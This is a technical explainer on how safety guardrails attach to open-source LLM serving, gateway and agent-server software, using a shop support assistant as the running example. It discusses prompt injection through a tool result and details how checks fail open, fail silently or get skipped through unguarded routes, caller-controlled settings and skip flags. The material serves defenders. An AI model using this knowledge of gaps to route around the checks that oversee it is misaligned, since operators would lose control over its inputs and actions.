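# Safety Guardrail Interfaces in Open-Source LLM Serving and Agent Frameworks

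## The layers of an open-source LLM system and where a safety check attaches

A guardrail is a check outside a large language model (LLM) that inspects the model's input, output or tool calls and can allow, change or block them. A tool call is structured output, made up of a function name and arguments, that other software executes, for example to query a database, send an email or run a shell command. A company that sells access to a hosted model can build these checks into its service. For example, developers who use OpenAI's hosted models can request moderation scores alongside a generated response, according to OpenAI's *Moderation* guide. An operator who runs an open-weight model on open-source software has to add the checks. That software comes in layers, often from separate projects, and the layer where a check is attached determines what text it receives and which requests reach it.

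### Four layers

The bottom layer is the inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or Ollama. It loads the model's weights and generates tokens, the word fragments that make up the model's output. A gateway, such as LiteLLM, often sits above the engine. It is a proxy that receives requests in a common format and forwards each one to one of many model backends.

The remaining two layers, the agent framework and the agent server, both run the model in a loop. They send a prompt, carry out any tool call in the reply, append the result to the conversation and send the conversation back, until the model gives an ordinary answer. Agent frameworks such as LangChain and the OpenAI Agents SDK are libraries that run this loop inside the application's own process. An agent server, such as OGX (formerly Llama Stack), runs it behind a network interface. Kubeflow's *Introduction* to OGX describes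 a single API call that runs the whole loop on the server, including tool calls, with a choice of model backends.

These are roles, and one product can fill several. llama.cpp's server has an experimental option that adds built-in tools for reading files and running shell commands. Debian's *llama-server* manual page of August 2026 lists this option as off by default. vLLM can also connect to tool servers, and its *Security* guide notes that none are active unless the operator opts in. Turning on either feature moves tool execution into the engine, where an agent framework's checks on its own tool calls do not run.

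### One request, followed through

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant, and a customer types "Where is order 4417?" The shop's application contains an agent framework, which sends requests through a gateway to vLLM. The assistant has one tool, a function that looks up an order.

The framework joins the customer's message to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and a description of the tool, and sends the result to the gateway. The gateway picks a backend and forwards the request. The engine turns the text into tokens and generates a call to the lookup function with the argument 4417. The gateway returns this call to the framework, which runs the function against the shop's database and gets back a record with the parcel's status, a delivery address and a note that somebody typed for the courier. The framework appends the record to the conversation and calls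 the model again through the gateway. This time the engine streams an answer in small chunks, which the customer reads as they arrive.

So a single question produces two model calls and one database query, and there are seven places where a check could sit.

| Point | Layer that can run the check | What the check receives in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming message | Application or agent framework | The customer's sentence alone |
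| Prompt, before each model call | Agent framework or gateway | System prompt, tool description and message; on the second call also the order record |
| Model output, after the first call | Gateway or agent framework | The function name and its argument, as text |
| Tool call, before execution | Agent framework | The same call, at the last moment when the function can still be stopped |
| Tool result | Agent framework | The order record, with the address and the courier's note |
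| Streamed answer | Gateway or agent framework | Chunks of the answer, while the customer reads |
| Finished answer | Gateway, agent framework or application | The whole text, after the last chunk |

If the shop used an agent server instead, the tool call and the tool result would exist only inside that server. The application would make one request and get one answer, so a check in the application could not inspect the tool call or the result.

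The middle rows are easy to neglect because most people picture a guardrail as a filter on what the user types and what the model answers. The courier's note, however, is text from an outsider that enters the model's prompt on the second call. It may contain instructions meant for the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and a check that reads only the customer's message never receives it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) notes that unsafe behaviour may also first appear in an agent's planning or tool calls while the final response looks benign. The paper's guard model audits the full record of an agent's steps before the agent delivers its final response. That is better than reading the response alone, but a check at that point can only withhold the answer. If the tool had issued a refund instead of looking up an order, the check would come too late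 to stop the payment.

Streaming poses a different problem because a check needs enough text to judge, and waiting for that text delays what the customer sees. *vLLM Proxy Implementation Guidelines* (May 2026), by the developer bbrowning, accepts some "look-ahead" buffering for safety filtering in proxies in front of vLLM, provided that the proxy never holds back the entire response and adds no more than 10 to 50 milliseconds per chunk. Over 100 chunks, that adds up to between one and five seconds. A check within this limit has only fragments of the answer to work with. To check the finished answer before the customer reads it, the operator has to give up streaming.

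### Hook, detector and policy

People use the word "guardrail" for three separate parts, and a fault in any of them leaves the system unprotected.

The hook is the point at which a framework or gateway calls the guardrail. LiteLLM's *Custom Guardrail* documentation gives three settings for it: before the model call, alongside it, or after the model responds. Running the guardrail alongside the call saves time, and the guardrail can still reliably block a bad request. But if it tries to mask the customer's phone number, the request may already have been sent to the model before the edit is made. The same detector with the same threshold therefore protects against different things depending on the hook.

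The detector is the model, rule or service that evaluates the content. It may be a regular expression that matches credit card numbers, or a language model trained for safety classification. It often runs on another machine. Red Hat's *Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* describes a setup in which OGX passes text to an orchestrator server, which calls the detectors. An inference engine can also host a detector. Redpanda's *ollama_moderation* page describes a data pipeline tool that sends prompts and responses to one of two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma, running on Ollama. Ollama treats the classifier like any other model, so the pipeline controls whether it runs.

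The policy turns the detector's output into a decision. OpenAI's moderation service gives developers scores and leaves them to decide whether to filter the content, send it to a human reviewer or act against the account. In open-source stacks the policy may be one line of configuration. The detector server in Open Data Hub's *Enabling AI safety with Guardrails* has a setting that lists which classifier labels count as safe, by default only 0. A configuration example from Traefik, whose guard plugin belongs to a commercial edition, blocks an answer if the guard model's reply contains "unsafe". Both rules are sensible for the detectors they were written with but may not work with another, which might number its labels differently or write "harmful" instead of "unsafe".

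Finally, the safety check returns a verdict to the framework: allow the content, block it, or transform it and pass on the altered version.

### Fail open, fail closed and silent failure

A detector on another machine will sometimes be unreachable. Suppose the shop's detector restarts just as the customer asks about order 4417, and the gateway's call to it times out. If the gateway forwards the question to the model anyway, it fails open, and the customer gets an answer to a message the detector never checked. If the gateway returns an error, it fails closed, and the customer waits although the question was harmless.

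A safety check can fail silently even when every component is running. Suppose the shop's policy blocks a message when the classifier's reply contains the word "unsafe", and the shop then switches to a more accurate classifier that writes "harmful" instead. The hook still runs on every request and the detector classifies correctly, but the policy never matches, so every message goes through, including harmful ones, with no error, refusal or log entry to indicate a problem.

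A gateway that fails open can still log each timeout for the operator to find, but it fails silently if it records the timeout as an ordinary "allow". Whether the operator can see the failure depends partly on what the result format can record. The Portkey gateway's format, documented by Mintlify, has separate fields for the verdict, an error, a skipped hook and the setting for failure on error. A fail-open interface that returned only true or false would return the same value for a message that a detector judged safe and one that no detector judged.

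### What the engines themselves provide

Documentation from 2026 for the four engines describes protections other than safety checks, although the engine would be the simplest place for those checks because every generated token passes through it.

vLLM's security guide covers network isolation, an API key, limits on the size of images and audio, and a way to keep one tenant from inferring another's prompts through timing. It lists no check on the content of a prompt or answer. vLLM does have plugins that process a model's input and output, but vLLM's *Serving Geospatial, Vision, and Beyond* restricts them to pooling models, which return vectors or scores instead of text. The post anticipates support for other endpoints; the API reference of June 2026 from vLLM still describes the plugins as a feature for pooling models.

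SGLang comes closer to having a place for a check. Its May 2026 list of native routes includes generation, scoring and classification with a reward model, but no moderation route. However, SGLang's plugin documentation says that its general plugins can insert code before, after or around any function. This is a general-purpose hook, so the operator has to supply the detector and the policy, and know which function to wrap. In *Starting to build a solution for FR* (2026), the developer mukesh-hai proposed a more specific mechanism, a chain of processors on SGLang's requests and responses that could be used for guardrails and removing personal data, among other things. Each processor would either abort the request on an error or run without holding it up, so the choice between failing closed and failing open would be explicit. This was a proposal posted for feedback, not a released feature.

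The llama.cpp server has options for API keys, output grammars and biases for or against particular tokens, but none for moderation. llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, in a copy from March 2026, recommends that users sanitise untrusted input before it reaches the model, and its suggested tools include models that detect prompt injection. The policy excludes these matters from what the project treats as a vulnerability. It also advises against exposing the server to an untrusted network. According to its May 2026 documentation, Ollama offers routes in the OpenAI and Anthropic formats and requires no authentication for local use. The feature list for the Anthropic-compatible route includes streaming, images, tools and reasoning, but not moderation.

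Grammars and token biases act on the scores that the model assigns to each candidate for the next token, and SGLang allows custom code at the same step behind a server flag, as NVIDIA's *Logits Processing* page explains. An operator can use these controls to force valid JSON or suppress a particular word. They do not check whether a well-formed answer is harmful, though they can look like safety features.

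One local server, LocalAI, does offer moderation. Its text-only route follows the format of OpenAI's moderation service, prompting a local model to classify the text and constraining the reply to a fixed JSON structure. According to LocalAI's *Moderation* page, the chosen model determines the quality of the classification. The route is separate from generation, so an application gets no moderation unless it supplies the hook that calls the route.

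Operators therefore put the check in a layer above the engine, which has advantages even apart from necessity. The engine has no information about who the customer is or what the lookup function does. An operator with three engines behind one gateway can also write its rules once. SCC DigitalHub's guide to guardrail patterns recommends a proxy for enforcing rules centrally and changing them without a new release of every client, and it lists an extra network hop and a potential bottleneck as drawbacks.

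According to the same guide, clients cannot bypass this central enforcement, but this holds only if every request to the engine goes through the gateway. vLLM's API key covers only some path prefixes, and other routes on the same server run inference without it. vLLM's guide recommends a reverse proxy that allows a short list of routes and blocks the rest. A proxy can also weaken the engine's protections by dropping fields it does not recognise, such as the secret value that vLLM uses against the timing attack between tenants. bbrowning warns that dropping unrecognised fields causes silent failures that are hard to debug.

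### Two older principles as a yardstick

Computer security researchers had named these problems long before language models existed. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or devices and that is tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out related design principles, two of which apply directly to guardrails.

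*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines complete mediation as the requirement that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". For guardrails, this means that every request or action must pass through a hook where a check runs. Coverage is the share that do, and a better detector does not raise it. The shop's gateway receives both model calls but not the database query, so a guardrail there leaves the query unmediated. Even within one gateway, coverage depends on someone writing the code. Contributors to LiteLLM, for example, are instructed to add guardrail support to an endpoint through a handler for that endpoint. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), which measured which actions such controls check, also notes that a "checked" action is one that crossed an enforcement point, where the decision may still have been wrong.

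The principle of fail-safe defaults bases access on permission rather than exclusion, so access is denied by default. A guardrail that fails closed follows this principle when its detector is down. In normal operation, most guardrails do the reverse, because they block what the detector recognises as harmful and permit everything else, including harmful content it has not learned to recognise. For free text it is hard to see an alternative, because nobody can list every acceptable customer question in advance. Tool calls are easier to restrict this way. The shop can permit the lookup function only for the logged-in customer's order numbers and refuse every other call.

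## What a guardrail interface receives and returns

Projects differ in what a hook sends to a guardrail and what verdict the guardrail returns. In some projects, a pass can also mean that no detector evaluated the content.

Llama Stack, the agent server now called OGX, called its guardrails shields and had a function named `run_shield`. LiteLLM's *[BETA] Generic Guardrail API* lets a vendor connect a guardrail to the gateway by running one web endpoint, without adding code to LiteLLM. The OpenAI Agents SDK and Guardrails AI, a Python library of checks called validators, use ordinary functions inside the application's process. Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library gives many detectors a common result type, and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit runs checks called rails.

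| Interface | What the guardrail receives | What it returns | Can a pass also mean that nothing was judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack `run_shield`, October 2025 | Messages and free-form parameters | A violation object or nothing | Yes |
| LiteLLM Generic Guardrail API, December 2026 | Text, images, tools, tool calls and the caller's identity; full messages on some routes | BLOCKED, NONE or GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED | Yes, if the guardrail skips part of the content; errors are separate |
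| OpenAI Agents SDK, 2025 releases | The run's context, the agent, and its input or output | A true-or-false tripwire and free-form details | Yes, but the run's result lists the guardrails that ran |
| Guardrails AI 0.6 | One value and its metadata | Pass or fail, with an optional corrected value | Yes |
| any-guardrail, Llama Guard wrapper | A prompt and optionally an answer | A `valid` flag, categories and the detector's raw reply | Yes, but the raw reply can reveal it |
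| NeMo Guardrails 0.24.0 | Depends on the rail | Allow, block or transform | Only if the rail's author returns "allow" without a judgement |

### What goes in

LiteLLM's guardrail request has the most fields. The gateway copies the text it finds in chat, image prompt, speech, reranking and pass-through requests into a list of strings, so a vendor can write one check for every route. However, the list doesn't show who wrote each string. In the shop's second model call, it could hold the operator's system prompt, the customer's question and the courier's note. A guardrail that should be stricter with outsiders' text than with the operator's cannot use the list to tell them apart.

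A separate field with the full messages and their roles solves this on the three chat routes, but LiteLLM sends it only when the guardrail checks the input. When the guardrail checks the model's answer, it gets the answer's text and any tool calls, but not the conversation. Some detectors need the question to judge the answer, because "Yes, two tablets is fine" may be harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page describes a wrapper that accepts both and judges the answer in the context of the prompt. With LiteLLM, a guardrail server that uses such a detector must either store each prompt and match it to the answer by call ID, or judge the answer alone.

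LiteLLM also passes the guardrail a hash of the API key and the user, team and organisation the key belongs to. A guardrail can combine these with the list of available tools to, for example, refuse a refund tool to every team but one. Llama Stack's `run_shield` took the shield's name, a list of messages and a set of parameters, with no dedicated field for the caller's identity or the available tools.

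The messages that the server passed to a shield also changed between versions. In Red Hat's task ticket *Spike*, a team that used a shield to validate users' questions on Llama Stack 0.2 reported that newer versions validated the entire conversation. A shield written to check one question then has to check earlier questions and answers too, so its verdicts can change without any change to its code.

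### What comes back

In Meta's October 2025 source code, `run_shield` returned an object with a single field, which held either a violation or nothing. A violation had a message for the user, free-form metadata and one of three levels. "Info" meant no action was needed, "warn" meant the conversation could continue with caution, and "error" meant blocking was needed.

The level matters only if the calling code reads it, and the examples in Llama Stack's *Safety Guardrails* never do. They refuse on any violation and otherwise treat the check as passed. Some also read the violation's type from a field that the October source code does not define, so a developer who copied them would probably get an exception when a shield found a violation. In the actual replies reproduced in fips-agents' *Configure Safety Shields*, a tutorial from 2026, the type is in the metadata.

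The larger problem is that an empty reply can mean either that the request is safe or that the shield did not check for the relevant harm. In the tutorial, a Llama Guard shield correctly returns an empty violation field for a question about healthy breakfasts. The tutorial's other shield, code-scanner, looks only for dangerous patterns in code, so it would return the same empty field for a request for drug-making instructions, which Llama Guard blocks. The reply includes neither the detector's name nor what it looked for, so someone reading a log of empty replies cannot tell whether any detector checked the request for drug-related content.

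Llama Stack's separate moderation call returned a better record of a judgement, with an identifier, the classifying model's name, a flag and optional scores for each category. But fips-agents' *10. Platform Mode and Guardrails* explains that moderation classified content and never blocked it.

LiteLLM treats a malformed guardrail reply as an error, not a pass, and blocks the request by default. A reply of NONE is still ambiguous because it means only that the request proceeds unchanged. For example, LiteLLM's sample guardrail server parses the arguments of each tool call to look for a suspicious file path. If the arguments do not parse, the server skips that check and returns NONE unless another check finds a problem. The server could avoid this by returning BLOCKED when it cannot parse the arguments.

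The third action, GUARDRAIL_INTERVENED, lets a guardrail edit the text, for example by masking a phone number, and send the rest on. LiteLLM then has to put the edited text back in the right place. If the guardrail returns a list of strings that does not match what LiteLLM extracted on the Responses route, LiteLLM rejects the request with an error rather than sending the unmasked version. For edited messages, the guardrail is supposed to return one for each message it received, but if the number differs, LiteLLM treats the returned list as a replacement for the whole conversation. A masking bug that drops one message would therefore remove it from what the model reads, with no error.

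The any-guardrail wrapper for Llama Guard has a similar gap. Llama Guard generates either "safe", or "unsafe" followed by category codes. The wrapper sets `valid` to false if the reply contains "unsafe" and to true otherwise, so an empty or garbled reply counts as valid. The result includes the raw reply, so an application can require it to be exactly "safe" before relying on the flag. Searching for "safe" anywhere in the reply would not work, because "unsafe" contains it. The library's wrapper for another classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, avoids this overlap by telling the model to end its reply with either VIOLATION or SAFE.

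Some detectors also cannot fill every field in a shared result type. The Llama Guard wrapper leaves the score empty, while the classifier described in *OpenAI Moderation*, another any-guardrail page, returns a probability for each of 13 categories. If an operator switches from OpenAI's classifier to Llama Guard, a rule that blocks content scoring above 0.8 has no score to test.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a guardrail function returns a tripwire flag and an open field for details. If the flag is true, the SDK raises an exception and the run stops. A single flag cannot express masking, and it is easy to misread. It is true when the guardrail finds a problem, whereas any-guardrail's `valid` field is true when the check passes, so a developer who connects the two has to negate the value. The result of a completed run also includes the results of its input and output guardrails, and an empty list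 means that none ran. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a separate library that replaces the ordinary OpenAI client, also attaches its results to the response.

In Guardrails AI, a validator returns a pass or a fail, and whoever attaches the validator chooses what happens on a fail. The library can raise an exception, substitute a corrected value, ask the model again, filter out the offending part, return nothing, or take no action. In the 0.6 releases, the default is to take no action, an option called `noop`. Suppose the shop's developer attaches a validator for phone numbers and forgets to choose an action. When the model's answer contains a phone number, the library records the failure but raises no exception and leaves the original text available to the application. If the application uses that text without checking the pass flag, the customer sees the number even though the validator detected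 it.

### RailOutcome in NeMo Guardrails

Before version 0.24.0 of NeMo Guardrails, the function behind a rail could return a bare value. A setting called `output_mapping`, or built-in rules for booleans and numbers, then turned the value into a decision. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.24.0 removed both. A rail now returns a `RailOutcome` that explicitly specifies allow, block or transform. Code that still passes `output_mapping` causes an error.

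A numeric score can be interpreted only if the interface specifies whether higher means safer or riskier. Suppose a rule treats numbers as safety scores and blocks anything below 0.5, but the shop's developer connects a detector that returns the probability of prompt injection. The rail then blocks the courier's note "Ring twice, dog in the yard", which scores 0.03, and allows a note with instructions aimed at the model, which scores 0.97.

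The shop would notice this mistake within minutes because it would block nearly all ordinary traffic. A similar mistake is harder to notice. Suppose true means allow, but the detector returns the string "safe" or "unsafe" instead of a boolean. Python treats any non-empty string as true, so code that only tests whether the value is true allows both. The check never blocks anything, and customers don't notice. With `RailOutcome`, the developer who knows the detector has to specify which of its answers means block.

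The release notes explain how to migrate but not why NVIDIA made the change. Other fixes in the same release suggest the reason, because they correct two cases in which NeMo Guardrails reported content as safe without a judgement. It had treated some unparseable replies from content-safety models as successful checks, and it now reports the error. Its endpoint for running checks without generating an answer used to return a pass when the requested rails could not run on the supplied messages, and it now returns an HTTP 422 error.

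The explicit type also has a separate value for masking, which a boolean cannot represent. The flow, the script that calls the rail, still has to check the outcome and act on it, because the type enforces nothing by itself. A custom flow written before the upgrade may misread the result if it tests for truth, since most Python objects count as true whatever they contain. Operators with custom rails should therefore test each one after upgrading, using a message that ought to be blocked.

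### From shields to a moderation endpoint

Llama Stack's safety interface changed several times before reaching its present form in OGX. In the original design, a developer registered a shield through an API call that specified its name and provider, such as Llama Guard. The developer then created an agent with lists of input and output shields, and the server screened every turn of that agent's conversations.

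The project later replaced its agents API with the Responses API, modelled on OpenAI's. With each request, the caller named the shields to use in a list called `guardrails`. The server ran those shields on the input and the output, and replaced the answer with a refusal if one fired. If the list was empty, the server enforced nothing. Because shields were now chosen per request rather than per agent, a developer could forget them on any single request.

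The refusal also omitted some of the detail in the violation object. The caller received a sentence ending in a phrase such as "flagged for: insecure-eval-use", which the fips-agents framework had to parse to find out what had triggered the refusal.

In *refactor!: remove Safety/Shields API and all connected code*, Sébastien Han (2026) proposed deleting the safety and shields APIs, seven detector integrations and the code that ran guardrails inside the agent loop. Han, who signed the work from a Red Hat address, opened it as draft pull request 5291 on 25 March. The draft removed a net 10,642 lines across 149 files. The project had already marked shields as deprecated. Han's stated reason was that "safety enforcement is better handled at the platform level", with NeMo Guardrails and guardrail orchestrators as examples.

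The first commit kept the `guardrails` parameter as a no-op, so the server accepted it but ignored it. If the project had released that version, an application that asked for Llama Guard on every request would have kept getting normal answers, with no safety check and no error. Han reported that 226 unit tests passed, but they could not have caught this because the pull request had deleted the safety tests along with the safety code. A later commit removed the parameter. This is safer only if the server rejects unrecognised fields, because otherwise it would still ignore `guardrails` without returning an error.

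The draft was still open on 1 April 2026, and the project later released a different design. The maintainers first renamed Llama Stack to OGX, explaining that the old name made people think the server worked only with Llama models. They said the server API was unchanged, and the fips-agents tutorial, which already uses the new name, still registers shields and calls `run_shield`. Two weeks after the rename, the maintainers announced OGX 1.0, in which the operator sets `moderation_endpoint` to the address of a moderation service and the caller sends `guardrails` set to true. OGX then calls the service during generation and blocks content that the service flags.

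| Design | What the operator sets up | What the caller sends |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack agents API | Registered shields | Shield names, once, when creating an agent |
| Responses API in Llama Stack and early OGX | Registered shields | Shield names, with every request |
| Pull request 5291, first commit | Nothing | `guardrails`, which the server ignores |
| Pull request 5291 on 1 April 2026 | Nothing | No guardrail parameter |
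| OGX 1.0 | The address of one moderation service | `guardrails` set to true, with every request |

The 1.0 announcement's paragraph on removed APIs mentions those for agents and fine-tuning but omits the safety API. The documentation was also slow to reflect the change. OGX's *API Providers* page still listed seven safety backends at the end of May 2026, while the documentation's front page in June described only the external moderation service. Some vendors' guides still use the older arrangement. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Using FMS Guardrails for AI safety* explains how to connect its orchestrator to OGX as an external safety provider. An operator therefore has to check which OGX version a distribution contains before following either set of instructions.

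OGX 1.5.0 came out on 9 October 2026, and its published feature list contains no safety or moderation API. The newer design should still work in that version because, under the OGX stability policy, a configuration file that loads in one minor release must load in the next, and removing a field from a stable request format requires a new major version.

The maintainers have a good case. A platform-level check covers applications whose developers never thought about safety, and a small project no longer has to maintain seven integrations with third-party detectors. Platforms do offer such checks. Red Hat (2026) made NeMo Guardrails generally available in OpenShift AI 3.4, where a platform component deploys it. The moderation format is also widely used, so operators can choose among compatible services, possibly including LocalAI's moderation route.

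A guardrail in front of OGX, like any check in front of an agent server, cannot see the tool calls made inside it. A guardrail between OGX and the inference engine can read the model's tool calls and the results that come back, but OGX itself carries out the calls to its built-in tools. Pull request 5291 would have left operators with only these two positions. OGX 1.0 restored a narrower check inside the server. The earlier built-in code scanner needed no extra model, but every operator now has to supply a moderation service. Such a service returns flags and scores, so it cannot mask a phone number and let the rest of the answer through. Callers also can no longer choose a code scanner for one request and Llama Guard for another.

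The caller also still decides whether the check runs. In June 2026, OGX's list of known limitations described guardrails for all requests as a feature request. Leaving the choice to the caller suits platform-level enforcement poorly, because an application that omits the field gets unmoderated answers even when the operator has configured moderation. The field is part of the Responses API, so it does not provide the check for applications that use the server's Chat Completions or Anthropic-compatible routes. An operator can use a gateway in front of OGX to add the field to every Responses request and block the routes that lack it.

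The operator's configuration can also fail. OGX's sample configuration reads the moderation service's address from an environment variable and leaves the setting empty if the variable is missing. The setting may also be empty when the variable is set. The sample uses the `:+` syntax, which, according to OGX's *Configuring a "Stack"*, inserts the text after the plus sign when the variable is set, and the sample has no text there. But a comment on the same page describes this form as an ordinary optional value, which contradicts that explanation. To find out whether the setting works, an operator can check the value the server loaded, then set `guardrails` to true and send a message that the moderation service flags when called directly.

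## Choosing which checks run in a gateway

OGX moderates a request only if the caller asks for it. In LiteLLM, the operator who writes the gateway's configuration, the administrator who issues API keys and the caller can each select guardrails for the same request. When their choices conflict, the outcome depends on which settings they used. This describes the behaviour in late 2026, around version 1.111.

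### How LiteLLM selects guardrails

The operator lists guardrails in LiteLLM's configuration file. Each entry has a name, a type, a mode and any settings the detector requires, such as an address and an API key. LiteLLM offers about 50 types. Most connect to a vendor's detector, but a few are not safety checks, such as one that shortens tool results to save tokens.

A guardrail's mode specifies the hook at which it runs. It runs before the model call in `pre_call` mode, alongside the call in `during_call` and after it in `post_call`. LiteLLM's quick-start guide also lists `logging_only`, in which the guardrail scans the exchange afterwards and cannot block anything. One guardrail can have several modes.

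Defining a guardrail does not turn it on. For each request, LiteLLM goes through three steps:

1. It collects the names of the guardrails that somebody has selected for the request. The caller can send names in a field called `guardrails`, an administrator can store them with an API key or a team, and the operator can list them under a model or in a policy.
2. At each hook, it picks out the configured guardrails whose mode matches that hook.
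3. Among these, it runs every guardrail with the setting `default_on: true`, and every other guardrail whose name it collected in step 1.

An older, undated copy of LiteLLM's source code contains the test behind the last two steps. In that copy, `logging_only` guardrails are an exception and run even if they are not default-on and nobody requested them.

Suppose the shop puts two guardrails in its gateway. One uses Microsoft's Presidio to find and mask personal data, such as phone numbers, before the model call. The other sends the model's answer to a detector the shop runs itself.

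```yaml
guardrails:
  - guardrail_name: mask-personal-data
    litellm_params:
      guardrail: presidio
      mode: pre_call
      default_on: true
  - guardrail_name: check-answer
    litellm_params:
      guardrail: generic_guardrail_api
      mode: post_call
      api_base: os.environ/ANSWER_CHECK_URL
```

The shop's application then sends three requests that differ only in the `guardrails` field.

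| `guardrails` field in the request | Before the model call | After the model responds |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | `mask-personal-data` runs | No check |
| `["check-answer"]` | `mask-personal-data` runs | `check-answer` runs |
| `[]` | `mask-personal-data` runs | No check |

The empty list in the third request has no effect on the mask, because default-on guardrails run regardless of what the caller sends. The second guardrail runs only when the application names it. Each list covers only one request, and the shop's agent framework makes two model calls for a question about an order. The customer reads the answer from the second call, so if the framework sends the guardrail's name only with the first call, that guardrail doesn't check the answer.

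All three requests can return the same answer text, but the `x-litellm-applied-guardrails` response header lists which guardrails ran for each. An application can also set `include_guardrail_response` to true to get a list of guardrail records in the response body, with each guardrail's mode, status and duration. The list is empty if no guardrail ran. Streamed responses do not include it.

### Which setting wins

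Callers can add guardrails but cannot remove a default-on guardrail by leaving it out. Several settings modify this rule, and many of them require a licence for LiteLLM Enterprise, the paid edition.

| Setting | Who controls it | Effect | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `default_on` | Operator | Runs the guardrail on every request | No |
| Names in the request | Caller | Adds guardrails | No for testing; LiteLLM describes offering the choice to users as an Enterprise feature |
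| Parameters in the request, such as a threshold | Caller | Changes what LiteLLM sends to the detector | Yes |
| Names stored with a key or team | Administrator | Adds guardrails for that key or team | Yes |
| Names listed under a model | Operator | Adds guardrails for that model | Yes |
| `modify_guardrails: false` | Administrator | Rejects a team's attempts to switch guardrails | Yes |
| Policy for all requests or for a model | Operator | Adds a group of guardrails | No |
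| Policy for a team or key | Operator | Adds or removes guardrails | Yes |

According to LiteLLM, seven built-in integrations also need the licence, including those for Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and secret detection, while the free edition includes Presidio and custom guardrails.

A `default_on` guardrail still runs when a caller sends it parameters, but the caller may be able to change how strict it is. For example, a caller can send a success threshold of 0.9, which may affect the check if the detector accepts a threshold from the request. An operator can prevent this by having the detector ignore such values. The older source code looked up these parameters by the guardrail's name without testing whether the guardrail was default-on. If the server had no licence, that version dropped the parameters and wrote a warning to the server log.

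LiteLLM administrators can also exempt a team from specific global guardrails. CodSpeed's performance report on this change, *feat(guardrails): per-team opt-out for specific global guardrails*, lists it as merged. A guardrail that runs "on every request" may therefore skip an exempt team.

LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrails* documents an older interface that let callers switch off a guardrail for one request. An administrator can block this for a team by setting `modify_guardrails` to false, and LiteLLM then rejects such attempts with a 403 error.

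LiteLLM's guide doesn't specify which guardrails run when a request lists different ones from its key. An operator who relies on key settings should send one such request and check the response header to see which guardrails ran.

An operator without the licence can still vary the checks in two ways. The first is to use a policy with a model condition, which LiteLLM does not label as requiring a licence. This has much the same effect as listing guardrail names under a model, which does require one. The second is to use a single default-on guardrail that picks its rules by the team named in LiteLLM's guardrail request, but LiteLLM then reports the same guardrail name for every team, and only the guardrail's own logs show which rules it applied.

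### Policies and inheritance

A policy is a named group of guardrails. It can inherit guardrails from another policy, add new ones and remove some of those it inherited. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Guardrail Policies* explains that a policy has no effect until the operator attaches it to all requests or to particular teams, keys, tags or models.

A request gets the guardrails of every policy that matches it. Suppose the shop attaches a baseline policy to all requests, with one guardrail that masks personal data and another that detects prompt injection. If the finance team's own policy adds an audit check, the team's requests get all three.

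The effect of removing a guardrail is less clear. Suppose the shop's test team uses invented customers and doesn't need masking. The operator writes a policy that inherits the baseline and removes the mask, then attaches it to that team. In LiteLLM's example of this setup, the test team ends up without the mask. But the baseline still matches the team's requests, so if attachments add up, it would restore the mask. The example is consistent with additive attachments only if a removal in one policy cancels an addition in another, which the documentation never states. The operator can check the result by sending the team's name to a test route, `/policies/resolve`, which returns the resulting guardrails and the attachments that matched.

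A fallback attachment gives a more predictable result. If the operator marks the baseline's attachment with `default: true`, LiteLLM applies the baseline only to requests that no other attachment covers, so the test team gets its own policy and everybody else gets the baseline. However, any attachment added later also displaces the baseline for the requests it covers. If a colleague attaches a policy with one extra check to a new model, requests to that model get the extra check but lose the baseline, unless the new policy inherits it.

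It is also unclear whether a policy can remove a default-on guardrail, because the older source code ran those guardrails without checking the list of names. A guardrail that needs exceptions is safer in a policy attached to all requests than under `default_on`.

When several policies match, LiteLLM runs them from the broadest attachment to the narrowest: all requests, then teams, keys, tags and models. Policies that the caller names in the request run last. If the global policy blocks a request, LiteLLM skips the narrower checks. An operator can change this order by giving attachments a priority number.

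Within a policy, all guardrails normally run and any failure blocks the request. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* offers an alternative called a pipeline, which runs guardrails in order and has a separate action for each outcome. An operator could run a fast pattern match first and send only the flagged messages to a slower, more accurate detector. This reduces cost and false alarms, but harmful text that the pattern match misses never reaches the second detector.

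### Narrowing a check on purpose

Checking all traffic causes false alarms, delays and detector charges. LiteLLM has options to exclude part of the traffic from checks, and each has a legitimate use.

LiteLLM can exclude system prompts from guardrail scans to avoid false alarms. Since version 1.103.0, guardrails on the Anthropic-format route have also scanned the system prompt at the top of the request. Some of Anthropic's desktop applications send a long system prompt every time, and a strict filter for prompt attacks can block it even when the user's message is harmless. Setting `skip_system_message_in_guardrail` to true stops the guardrail from scanning that prompt, but the model still receives it. On this route, the flag does not cover system messages in the middle of the conversation, because they come from the client, not the operator.

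A similar flag, `skip_tool_message_in_guardrail`, leaves out tool results. Scanning them takes time and money because they can be long and an agent framework typically resends earlier results with every model call. But the note from the shop's courier enters the prompt in a tool result. An operator can set the flag for the whole gateway and override it for a single guardrail, so the shop could still scan tool results for prompt injection while skipping them in its other guardrails.

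Both flags work on the Chat Completions and Anthropic Messages routes for guardrails that use LiteLLM's common text-extraction layer, including Presidio, Amazon's Bedrock guardrails, OpenAI's moderation service and the Generic Guardrail API. The flags generally have no effect on guardrails that read the raw request through their own hooks. Among these, LiteLLM names Aporia, DynamoAI, Javelin, Lasso, Pangea, Google's Model Armor, Azure Content Safety, Guardrails AI, Aim, Cato Networks, and its own tool-permission and tool-server checks. Lakera's newer version uses its own hook but supports both flags, and the secret detector supports only the flag for tool results.

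A guardrail that ignores these flags checks more than the operator intended, which immediately causes extra false alarms but no loss of protection. The operator can lose protection later by switching to a guardrail that obeys the flags. Suppose the shop sets the tool-result flag for the whole gateway while using Lasso, which ignores it. If the shop then switches to Bedrock, the forgotten flag takes effect and Bedrock never scans the courier's notes.

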